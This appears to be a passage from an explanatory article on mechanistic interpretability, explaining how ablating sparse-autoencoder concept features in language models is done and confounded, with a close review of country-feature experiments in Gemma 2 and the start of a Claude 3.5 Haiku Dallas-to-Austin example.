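# Ablating concept features in language models: what it shows about cause, and what confounds it

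## What concept features are and what ablating one can show

A concept feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that seems to represent something, such as China or the state of Texas. Researchers ablate a feature by removing it while the model processes a prompt, then compare the answer with the one the unmodified model gives. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations that produce them. If a model no longer answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital of China, that is some evidence that the removed pattern had to do with China.

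The strength of the evidence from an ablation depends on what else the edit changed. If the model then answers a question about China wrongly, the edit may have removed the concept of China, degraded the model's output in general, or made one particular word harder to produce. If it degraded the output in general, the model would also get the capital of Peru wrong.

### From a prompt to an answer

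A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given "the capital of China is", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit z, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Longer text comes from picking a token, appending it to the prompt and repeating the step. The experiments here mostly concern a single step.

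These models are transformers, which keep a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process it within one position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of what the earlier layers have added. The logits come from the final vector at the last position. In the China prompt, information about the country enters the stream at the token "China", and attention layers have to carry whatever the answer needs to "is", where the model predicts the next token.

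An activation, written h below, is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore usually look for directions instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations, with a strength at each token, that a researcher takes to represent a concept.

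A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns h into a long list of strengths a, most of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

a = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D a + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small:

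‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W_D is the direction d of one feature. The SAE therefore rewrites the activation as

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant offset and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary, and its single features also go by the name of latents. The dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained hold between roughly 4,000 and 65,000 features, with as few as 20 active at a time.

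The training objective favours a compact description of the activations and doesn't refer to China or any other concept. Whether compact descriptions match the concepts a model uses has to be tested, and some results so far are discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with known features, in which the SAEs recovered 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but a good reconstruction is no longer enough to infer that the dictionary lists the right concepts.

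### Finding the features for a concept

Suppose someone has trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for some layer. Which of them, if any, stand for China?

The most direct way to label a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is strongest, and read them. If they are about Shanghai, Mandarin and the Yangtze, the feature gets the label "China". Lindsey and colleagues labelled features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's MLP layers. They fixed the labels before they measured any intervention, so that the results could not influence the labels. The method's weakness is that it relies on a selection of passages, those on which the feature is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, cites a 2021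 demonstration by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which an interpretation based on a unit's top passages failed when the context changed.

People can't read passages for tens of thousands of features, so researchers use another language model to label them. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues use, the labelling model writes a description of a feature from example passages, then uses only that description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* finds that SAEs for ordinary models and SAEs for models with random weights get similar scores in many settings, so a feature can have an accurate label even when the network has learned nothing.

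Labels also sometimes leave out the relevant concept. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features behind country facts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had Spain in its labels, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland, so a keyword search over the labels would have been misleading in both cases.

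Researchers can find a concept's features without labels by contrasting prompts. They take prompts that involve the concept and prompts that do not, average each feature's strength over each set, and keep the features with the largest gap between the two averages. The two sets need to differ only in the concept, but they rarely do. Prompts about China, for example, also contain the string "China" and probably more Chinese surnames and mentions of trade. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that features chosen by contrast in work on reasoning often tracked the wording that goes with reasoning.

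The last common tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts from h whether the concept is present by computing a weighted sum w·h. The researcher can then search the dictionary for features whose directions are similar to w. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains information about the concept, but not whether later layers use it.

Tiwari and colleagues measured that gap. Their probe separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of one layer twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature, and then ablated sets of equal size. Ablating features near the top of both rankings flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features ranked high only by the probe flipped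 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Yet the features ranked high only by the probe shifted the probe's reading far more (a relative shift of 0.24, against 0.05). So ablation can change what the probe measures while leaving most answers unchanged. The test covered one model, one layer and one probe, though the ordering held over five resamples and on held-out data.

All four methods record which features occur with the concept on ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such records do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. In their simplest case, two quantities always take the same value, but the output depends on only one of them. A probe on the unused quantity predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that quantity has no effect. In a language model, the pair might be a feature for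 China and a feature for the spelling of the word "China". If the two always switch on together, observation cannot show which one the later layers use. Changing only one puts the model in a state that none of the observed prompts produced, and the observations give no information about its behaviour there.

The problem looks considerable in practice. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues removed single features and asked whether the answer's log-probability went up or down. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small push, got the direction right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a probe got it right in 17–35%. The comparison is a little hard on the probe, because it looked only at the last token and a prediction of no change counted as a miss. They also give an example, which they chose after the main analysis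 and which therefore serves only as an illustration. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that their observational score ranked highest barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd, an edit a quarter the size, raised it to 0.403, even though that feature appeared to be about Turkish.

### Taking a feature out

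The ablation itself is a subtraction. The model runs as usual up to the SAE's layer, the encoder gives the strength a of the target feature at each token, and the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution before the remaining layers run:

h′ = h − a·d

Subtracting a feature's contribution changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, because a is zero there. Where the feature is active, the subtraction does not remove everything along d. Features in a dictionary are not at right angles to each other, so another feature whose direction partly overlaps with d still contributes along d. To remove several features, one subtracts the sum of their contributions.

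The subtraction also leaves the reconstruction error e in place, as it should. Some experimenters instead replace the activation with the SAE's output after setting the feature to zero, which gives h − e − a·d. This unintentionally removes the error too, and the error can be much larger than the feature's contribution. In the dictionary that Tiwari and colleagues used, the cosine between activation and reconstruction averaged 0.89. At that cosine, the error is at least 46% of the activation's length (the square root of 1 − 0.89²). Ablating the features from the top of both rankings removed only 5.7% of the activation's length. By subtracting, Tiwari and colleagues avoided an additional edit about eight times the size of the ablation.

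*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms Gurnee's earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities significantly more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The gap shrinks when the random points are more like real activations, and it nearly vanishes at one layer, so the effect is less strange than it first looked. But the reconstruction error still changes the output before any concept is ablated.

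Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deal with the error in a second way. They run the model on the reconstruction both with and without the feature, so e is missing from both runs and the runs differ only in the feature. The drawback is that the baseline is no longer quite the original model. When Deng and colleagues edit features, they replace the activations at every layer with SAE output, which affects how to interpret their numbers.

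Subtracting the whole contribution is zero-ablation. Mean-ablation sets the strength to its average ā over some body of text:

h′ = h − (a − ā)·d

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider setting an activation to its mean slightly more principled than setting it to zero, since zero has no special meaning for a model's activations in general. This objection is weaker for SAE features. A feature for China is zero on most text, so later layers receive roughly zero from it when China does not come up. Its mean is also close to zero. For example, a feature with strength 50 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5.

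An interchange intervention replaces the feature's value by the value a* that it takes on another prompt:

h′ = h + (a* − a)·d

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exchanging activations between two prompts over ablation in most situations. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the exchange affects only what differs between the landmarks, and not the processing of English or of the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablation, by contrast, can disturb the answer through any part of the computation that used the activation. Exchanged values also tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

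### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the probability of the right answer, but the same change in a logit can change that probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda place more trust in the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as z(Beijing) − z(Lima). This equals the logarithm of the ratio P(Beijing)/P(Lima). It suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum, and each addition to the stream adds roughly its own amount to the difference. A change that raises the logits of all city names equally cancels out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of metric matters. In one factual-recall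 experiment on GPT-2 XL, probability made the last token of the subject's name look much more important than logit difference did. But an ablation that simply breaks the model also shrinks the logit difference, because it moves all logits toward the same level, so the result can look like removing the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual answers as well.

KL divergence compares the whole output at once. With p for the probabilities before the edit and q for those after,

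KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

in units called nats. It is zero only if nothing moved. Noël's experiments use it as the readout, and so do Deng and colleagues for picking out influential groups of features. It gives the size of a shift and no hint of where the probability went.

### Three ablations with the same effect on one prompt

In an example with invented numbers, three ablations each cut P(Beijing) on "the capital of China is" from 0.97 to 0.05. One removes China from the model's computation, another damages the output in general, and the third suppresses only the word "Beijing". We can't distinguish these effects using the China prompt alone.

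| | No ablation | China removed | Output damaged | "Beijing" suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Beijing), capital of China | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(Lima), capital of Peru | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| P(yuan), currency of China | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Fall for Beijing minus fall for Lima | | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Fall for Beijing minus fall for yuan | | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

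KL divergence on the China prompt does not help. Lump all tokens other than "Beijing" together, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. What remains is

0.97 × ln(0.97/0.05) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.95) ≈ 2.88 − 0.10 ≈ 2.77 nats

and this is a floor under all three ablations. If the suppression lowers the "Beijing" logit alone, it sits exactly on the floor, because the other tokens keep their proportions. The other two will lie somewhat higher, by an amount that depends on how they spread the freed probability. Nobody could tell from a reading of 3.5 nats whether the rest went to Madrid and Warsaw or to punctuation marks.

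Asking about another entity with the same relation shows whether an ablation did general damage. Beijing fell by 0.92 in every case. Lima fell by 0.01 when the ablation removed China and by 0.86 when it damaged the output, so subtracting Lima's fall from Beijing's leaves 0.91 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. But the same subtraction gives 0.92 when the ablation only suppressed the word "Beijing", so this test alone would wrongly rank that edit slightly above the one that removed China.

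Asking about China's currency as well as its capital distinguishes removing the concept of China from suppressing the word "Beijing". Removing the concept should make the model fail both questions. The ablation does lower the currency score, from 0.90 to 0.04, while suppressing "Beijing" leaves it unchanged. The currency question alone would not be enough, because the damaged model fails it too.

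If the ablation makes "Lima" less likely but leaves "yuan" unchanged, that would suggest the feature represents the relation "capital of" rather than a country. If neither answer changes, the ablation may have affected either the word "Beijing" or the single fact that Beijing is China's capital. A prompt that calls for "Beijing" without asking about a capital, such as one about the host of the 2008 Olympics, could help distinguish between the two.

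The subtraction works here partly because the starting probabilities, 0.97 and 0.96, are close. Suppose Lima had started at 0.999, and an ablation lowered the logit of every right answer by 4 while leaving the other logits fixed. Beijing would drop from 0.97 to 0.37, while Lima would drop only from 0.999 to 0.95. The difference between the drops, 0.55, would look like a fairly specific effect, even though the ablation lowered both logits by the same amount. Comparing log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), avoids this problem because both answers' log-odds fall by exactly 4. For the table above, both scales lead to the same verdict, since subtracting the Peru result on the log-odds scale gives about 6.2, 1.0 and 6.4.

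The same ambiguity arises in real experiments. To check for general damage, Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that every answer after an ablation was still "True" or "False". This rules out a collapse into gibberish, but not a bias toward one of the two words. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". They take this imbalance as a sign that the features carry a signal of truth. That may well be right, but features that merely favoured the token "True" would produce the same imbalance. A natural next test would be to repeat the same statements with other answer words, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

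### Affecting an answer, being necessary for it, representing a concept

An ablation can support claims of quite different strength, and write-ups do not always keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that the feature affects the answer. To support it, removing the feature must change the model's output on the target prompt more than removing comparable random features does. The feature ranked 23rd in the Turkey example arguably meets this standard, even though the model did better without it. Meeting the standard doesn't show what the feature represents.

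A stronger claim is that the feature is necessary for the answer, meaning that the model fails without it on the prompts in question. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two small circuits. In an AND circuit, the output needs both components, so removing either one breaks it. In an OR circuit, either component is enough, so removing them one at a time has no effect and both look irrelevant. Transformers contain OR arrangements, including backup components that compensate after an ablation, which is known as self-repair. Dictionaries can cause a similar problem by spreading one concept over many features. Karvonen and colleagues note that increasing a few of these features may be enough to change the model's behaviour, whereas zero-ablation removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found them all. If the model still answers "Beijing" after an ablation, the feature may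 be unnecessary or the set of ablated features may be incomplete.

A feature can be necessary for an answer about China without representing China, which is what people usually want to claim. Presumably the model needs both the country and the relation to complete "the capital of China is" with "Beijing", as in an AND circuit. A feature for "capital of" would then be necessary for the answer even though it doesn't represent China. To claim representation, one needs to show that ablating the feature makes the model fail on China's capital, currency and language but leaves the corresponding answers for other countries intact. Evidence of sufficiency also helps. If swapping the China features for another country's makes the model give that country's capital and currency, as Deng and colleagues found with China and Nigeria, the features look sufficient to set which country the answer is about.

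Hoang and colleagues removed the same concept features across many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and found that a feature rarely has the same effect everywhere. Even for features tied to factual attributes, the logit changes typically spread over several directions. This variation is desirable in a feature for China, because removing the country ought to lower "Beijing" after one question and "yuan" after another. A feature that lowered the same word every time would look more like the suppressed "Beijing" in the invented example. They conclude that what a feature detects, whether it matters to the output and how its effect varies are separate questions that each need their own measurement.

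How narrowly one can name a feature's concept depends on which other entities are tested. Suppose that ablating a feature stops a model from naming Beijing as China's capital and the yuan as its currency, but the model can still name Lima as Peru's capital. The feature could represent China, but it could also represent East Asia, since Peru shares little with China. Asking the model for the capital of Japan would help distinguish the two.

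## Country features in Gemma 2 2B

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment close to the invented China one on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They looked for the features behind facts about ten countries' capitals, currencies and main languages, set those features to zero, and recorded which words the model then ranked highest. The countries were China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The unmodified model gets all thirty facts right, so a wrong answer after an ablation comes from the edit.

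They call the country the concept, and "capital", "currency" or "language" the relation. They also tried the method on two other tasks: translating 11 English words into Spanish, French and German, and transforming 8 English verbs in five ways, such as putting them in the past tense or giving their first letter. The method did worst on the verbs, and those failures help readers judge how good the country results are.

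### From one prompt to a group of features

The procedure starts with a single prompt, which gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in three example sentences and ends with the incomplete sentence "The capital city of China is". At each of the model's 26 layers, a ready-made SAE with 16,384 features converts the residual stream into feature strengths. Deng and colleagues keep only the five strongest features per layer at each token.

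Next they link features in neighbouring layers. For a feature in one layer and a feature in the next, they list the strengths x and y at every token of the prompt and compute the Pearson correlation:

ρ = cov(x, y) / (σₓ σᵧ)

This is 1 when the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion. They draw a link if ρ is above 0.9.

The threshold selects features that are active in the same places, even if they mean different things. Two features that are each active only at the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1 whatever they represent, so a feature for China and a feature for the spelling of "China" would be grouped together. The example sentences help to keep broader features out. A feature for East Asia, for instance, might be active only at "Korea" and "China", and equally at both. In a prompt of 32 tokens, its correlation with a feature active only at "China" would be 30/√(31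 × 60), or about 0.70, which is too low for a link. But if it were only 40% as strong at "Korea" as at "China", the correlation would be 0.93, and it would still pass.

They then remove any feature active on more than 1% of tokens, using an online catalogue that lists how often each feature is active in a large body of text. They also remove any feature that has no links left. The remaining features form connected components, groups in which any feature can be reached from any other by following links. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted about 70 components per prompt in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work that covers only the countries.

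To find the components that matter, they ablate each one as a whole and measure the KL divergence from the original output. Two or three components usually produce a much higher divergence than the others. A component could also rank high because ablating it garbles the output, so they make the final selection by hand.

They first tried to select components by label. Most country components had labels with a recognisable theme, but the labels for components from Spain prompts never named Spain, and some components for translation languages had labels about programming. So for the country task they ablated the leading components, read the model's new top answers, and kept the components that "yielded the most compositional changes", meaning changes that replaced either the country or the relation in the question and kept the other.

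The resulting groups were stable across prompts. The leading China component from the capital prompt was identical to that from the currency prompt, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few links. In the later experiments, the China component consisted of the features shared by all three China prompts, and the components for the other countries and the relations were defined the same way. Some of this stability is unsurprising, since every China prompt contains the word "China" and many features at that token presumably respond to the word itself. But the stability does show that the China component is not specific to capitals.

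### What the model answered without China

The table gives the model's top answers for China and Nigeria, with probabilities in percent. Some answers are only the first piece of a word or name. "Ren" begins "Renminbi", "Ha" begins "Hausa", and "New" presumably begins "New Delhi".

| Question | Before | After ablating the country | After ablating the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97 | Madrid 39, Warsaw 10, Rome 9.5, Paris 6.1, Berlin 5.0 | the 12, China 6.7, Beijing 6.4, Shanghai 5.0, a 2.7 |
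| Currency of China | Yuan 80, Ren 14 | Euro 64, Lira 20, Krone 3.1 | Yuan 59, Ren 14, Yen 1.9 |
| Language of China | Mandarin 59, Chinese 37 | Spanish 49, English 22, French 6.7 | Chinese 24, China 18, Mandarin 11 |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85, Lagos 11 | New 7.7, Islamabad 7.3, Kathmandu 6.0, Delhi 5.7, Tehran 4.9 | Lagos 17, the 12, Nigeria 7.1, called 5.1, Abuja 3.4 |
| Currency of Nigeria | Naira 93 | Franc 16, Euro 9.1, D 7.4 | Naira 62, Dollar 6.0, Niger 4.3 |
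| Language of Nigeria | English 72, Ha 11 | English 50, French 31, Spanish 2.1 | Nigeria 40, English 14, Nigerian 9.8 |

With the China component ablated, Beijing drops from 97% to below 5%, since it is no longer among the top five answers. Those five are all European capitals and together hold 70% of the probability. The model has evidently kept the information that the answer should be a capital city but lost the information about which country's. One would expect this if "which country" and "which fact" are separate inputs to the answer and the ablation removed only the first.

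If the ablation had damaged the output in general, it should have shifted probability to punctuation and frequent words, not to five capital cities.

The ablation also did more than suppress the word "Beijing". Before the ablation, all other answers together had about 3% of the probability. The most likely were "Be", "Peking", "Shanghai" and "Xi". If only Beijing's logit had fallen, the other answers would have kept their proportions and grown about thirtyfold, putting Peking near 11% and Shanghai near 7%. Madrid reached 39%, although it started below 0.11% and could have reached 4% at most in this way.

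The answers to the other two China questions fit the same reading, with euros and lire replacing yuan and Spanish replacing Mandarin. "Spanish" also occurs in the example sentences of the language prompt, so the model may partly be copying. The example capitals, Lima, Seoul and Riyadh, don't appear among the leading answers after the ablation. Ablating one component therefore changes three answers about China, each to another answer of the right kind.

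Ablating the "capital" component gives the reverse pattern. The model's leading answers now include "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", so information about the country remains, but information about which fact to give seems to be lost. This result is less clear than the one for the country component, because the five leading answers hold only 33% of the probability between them, and general damage might also produce a flattened distribution with "the" on top. But general damage wouldn't explain why three of the five are Chinese names.

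For currency, the relation component hardly matters. Ablating it leaves "Yuan" at 59% and "Naira" at 62%, far ahead of everything else. The clean split between country and relation therefore holds only for capitals and, somewhat less, for languages. Perhaps the three example sentences about currencies make the relation so clear that other features supply it too.

Ablating Nigeria leaves "English" as the top answer, at 50%. We can learn little from this, because a model without information about which country the question is about might well guess English.

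The two capital prompts are identical except for the country's name, but the model predicts Madrid, Warsaw and Rome when the China component is ablated, and New Delhi, Islamabad and Kathmandu when the Nigeria component is ablated. If each ablation removed all of the model's information about the country and nothing else, the predictions should be the same. So either some information about the country survives in features outside the component, or the ablation itself pushes the model toward particular answers, and the table doesn't show which.

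Evidence from the translation task favours the explanation that some information survives ablation. When Deng and colleagues ablated the component for "fish" and pushed the model toward translating other words instead, it often produced words for the sea, a river or a boat. Other features evidently still carried information related to water.

The table isn't independent confirmation, because they chose the components partly for producing this kind of answer. But they chose from only the two or three components per prompt that stood out by KL divergence, and picking the best of three seems unlikely to turn a meaningless ablation into a list of five European capitals. The selection does hide how often the method fails. On translation and verbs, they found no single component that gave a clean change, and had to merge several components for each word, verb or relation.

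### Putting Nigeria in China's place

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues ablated the component for the country in the prompt and amplified the component for another country. They raised each feature in the second component by a fixed fraction of the highest strength they had recorded for that feature. They counted the edit as a success if the model gave the second country's answer. The prompts had a new format, with a question, an instruction to answer in at most two words, and no example sentences.

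With China ablated and Nigeria amplified, the model gives "Abuja" a probability of 87% when asked for China's capital, "Naira" 75% when asked for its currency, and "English" 71% when asked for its language. The next most likely answers to the language question include Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, all languages of Nigeria. Across all pairs of countries and all three questions, swapping the country worked in 96% of cases. Swapping the relation, such as getting China's currency when the question asks for its capital, worked in 93% of cases, and swapping both at once worked in 90%.

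These rates come from ablation and amplification together, so they don't isolate the effect of ablation. Amplifying the Nigeria component might override China even with the China component in place, and the paper reports no run with amplification only. The 96% rate is evidence that a country's component is sufficient to set which country the answer is about, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs the ablated component.

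Steering provides some evidence against general damage. Even after the ablation, the model can still produce Abuja, Naira and English in reply to three different questions, so it can still look up facts. The three answers also show that the Nigeria component doesn't just promote one word. The component also works in the new prompt format, a bare question, where it should have failed if it depended on the example sentences.

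The success percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because each is for the amplification strength that worked best on the same prompts, out of strengths tried in steps of 0.05. For countries the best strength was 0.10. Success was 87% at 0.05 and 84% at 0.15, so choosing the best strength didn't inflate the result by much. At 0.25 success was down to 22%, evidently because too much amplification spoils the answer. Relations can be amplified over a wider range, with success at 85% or above from 0.35 to 0.55.

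The scoring is also generous, because an answer of up to five tokens counts as correct if it contains the target. Steering a question about China's language toward Nigeria's capital made "Lagos" the top next token, at 73%, and the full answer named both Lagos and Abuja, the capital. An unedited model would also pass 12 of the 270 country trials, because they swap countries that share the same answer. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States all have English as the listed language.

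They repeated the experiment with only one feature per country or relation, the one whose ablation gave the highest KL divergence. Success fell to 83% for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over a population of features. The gap supports this, but the choice of single feature was not ideal, because the feature that shifts the output most may not be the one that best represents the country. They also don't report a separate search for the strength that a single feature needs.

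For Gemma 2 9B, a larger model of the same family, Deng and colleagues report success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%, and components that again look alike across prompts. They don't list its answers after ablation alone. In the earlier version of their paper, 28 of the 30 rates for swapping both country and relation are the same for both models. Most of these are 100% and would match anyway, but the matches include 11% for Russia's currency, 72% for Japan's and 50% for China's language. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the 92% needs to be checked against the raw results before it counts as a replication.

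The success rates for individual countries are unstable in the smaller model too. Between the two versions of the work, the rate for Japan's currency fell from 72% to 22% and the rate for Russia's rose from 11% to 50%, although the amplification strengths were the same. The average over all thirty stayed at 90%.

### Effects on unrelated questions

To check for damage elsewhere, as the capital of Peru did in the invented example, Deng and colleagues ablated the components from each task and measured the model's accuracy on all three:

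| Components ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Word translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verb transformation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

When the ablated components and the questions come from the same task, questions that overlap with the ablation are left out. When China is the ablated country, for example, the question about its currency is presumably left out, since the model would otherwise have got many such questions wrong.

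Ablating one country's component left the facts about other countries intact, which is about the best result this measure allows. The small loss on translation may come from features that countries and their languages share. Japan is among the ten countries, and an average that rounds to 1.00 allows almost no errors, so the China component is unlikely to be a general East Asia component. If it were, ablating it would also have made the model get facts about Japan wrong, such as its capital or currency.

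Accuracy is a coarse measure, however, because it depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how confident the model was. If the right answer's probability fell from 97% to 60%, a loss of about 3 in log-odds, accuracy would still be 1.00. Some questions are also easy to guess. An edited model that answers "Euro" whenever it can't identify the country will still be right about France, Germany and Spain. Capitals are a harder test because no two of the ten countries share one.

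The ten countries also include few close neighbours. Japan is the only other East Asian country and Nigeria is the only African one, so testing on these countries would not detect a Nigeria component that also covered Ghana.

The bottom row shows an unspecific ablation. Ablating components for verbs such as "hide" and "possess" made the model fail 27% of questions about countries, 36% of translations and 37% of questions about other verbs or transformations. The errors about countries don't mean that the verb features store facts such as the capital of France. If someone had tested these components only on verbs, the errors would have looked like evidence that the features represent verbs.

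Steering with the verb components also worked poorly, succeeding in 48% of cases when swapping the verb, 23% when swapping the transformation and 19% when swapping both. Most failed outputs in the last two groups were unintelligible or unrelated to the prompt, such as one word repeated over and over. The verb components therefore did poorly on both the specificity test and the steering test, and this consistency is a reason to trust both tests when the country components do well on them.

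It is harder to determine why the verb components did so much damage. They may contain features that the model uses for many purposes. They may also be large, because each verb or transformation is a union of several components, and removing more features disturbs the model more. A matched control that removes the same number of randomly chosen features with similar activity would separate the two explanations, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one.

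The lack of a random control is less serious for the country components, because the other components of each prompt, about 70 of them, serve as a rough substitute. They also consist of rare features that are active on the prompt, and ablating most of them barely changed the output. They are not matched in size to the country components, which may therefore stand out partly because they are bigger. But size alone would not explain why the wrong answers are capitals after one ablation and Chinese names after another.

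### Reconstruction error and common features

Because their edits run on SAE output, Deng and colleagues drop the reconstruction error at every layer. Neuronpedia's page for the layer 12 SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists the effect of doing this at that layer alone, with nothing ablated. The model's average loss per token on ordinary text rises from 2.94 to 3.05, and the KL divergence from the original output is 0.10. If all 26 layers added that much divergence, the total would be 2.6 nats, close to the minimum of 2.77 nats for a fall from 97% to 5%. The divergences may not simply add, since each SAE after the first receives activations that the earlier ones have already distorted.

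Whether this affects the results depends on the baseline. If the "before" run used the plain model, every measured change would include the reconstruction error. The paper doesn't state which baseline it used, but its plots suggest that the baseline also ran on SAE output. The scale for single features in country components goes down to about 0.0001 nats, and for verbs even lower. Such values would be impossible if only the ablated run had lost the reconstruction error. If both runs lacked the error, it largely cancels out of the comparison. The specificity test is also reassuring, because the model still answered nearly every question about other countries correctly in runs that dropped the error.

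The error may also contain information about the country. In a side experiment, they used transcoders instead of SAEs, and for some prompts they could ablate essentially all of the strongest features without changing the answer. They attribute this at least partly to information in the error. If the same holds for the SAEs, then either the China features or the error can produce "Beijing", as in an OR circuit. Ablating the features would then change the answer once the error is removed, but might not change it in the unmodified model. Subtracting the China features from the full activation, with the error left in place, would test this directly.

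Filtering out common features also affects the results. In preliminary experiments, ablating features above the 1% threshold made the model's text incoherent in both grammar and meaning. These dictionaries therefore contain features whose ablation causes general damage, and the method discards many of them before measuring anything. This is sensible for finding features for China, but it means that the good specificity of the country components is partly due to the filter and doesn't generalize to all SAE features.

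The filter could also remove relevant features. The model may represent China through a combination of common features, such as one for place names, and rare ones, in which case the method would find only the rare ones. Common features also take up places among the five strongest at each token before the filter removes them, so the analysis may miss a weaker but relevant feature.

### The country or its name

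The China component contains features from nearly every layer, and eight of the ten country components begin at the first layer. After one layer, the residual stream at "China" probably holds little beyond the identity of the word. Ablating the component from that layer on may therefore resemble blanking out the word in the prompt. A model that reads "The capital city of", then a gap, then "is" would probably also guess some capital.

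On this reading, the ablation does remove the information about which country the question concerns, and the wrong answers can be interpreted as before. But the result no longer shows that the features represent China rather than the word "China", because both prompt formats use the country's ordinary English name. One test would be to ask for the capital of the country whose largest city is Shanghai and see whether ablating the same features still removes "Beijing". Another test would be to ablate only the later layers of the component, because by then the model has had time to retrieve facts about the country.

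The verb "sink" illustrates the risk. When Deng and colleagues asked the model for the past tense of "break" and "hide" while steering it toward "sink", it answered "sought" and "slid". Both are past tenses, but neither is the past tense of "sink". Deng and colleagues suggest that the features they had taken to represent "sink" may represent words that begin with s.

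## Texas and France inside Claude models

Every prompt in the Gemma experiments named the country it asked about, so the ablated features might have represented the word "China" rather than the country. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku by using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so any active features for Texas must come from the model's own processing.

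The model could also reach "Austin" without going through Texas. It may have memorised from similar sentences in training that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and that it also uses a memorised shortcut.

### From Dallas to Austin

They began with an attribution graph, a diagram of which active features contribute to which later ones and to the answer. To build it, they replaced the model's MLP layers with their transcoder, which has 30 million features, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. After pruning weak contributions, they sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings and similar roles. The groups included Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Features in the "say"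 groups make particular outputs more likely.

The graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". These paths are in the replacement model, but Claude itself might work differently. The researchers therefore inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model and measured how the other groups and the answer changed.

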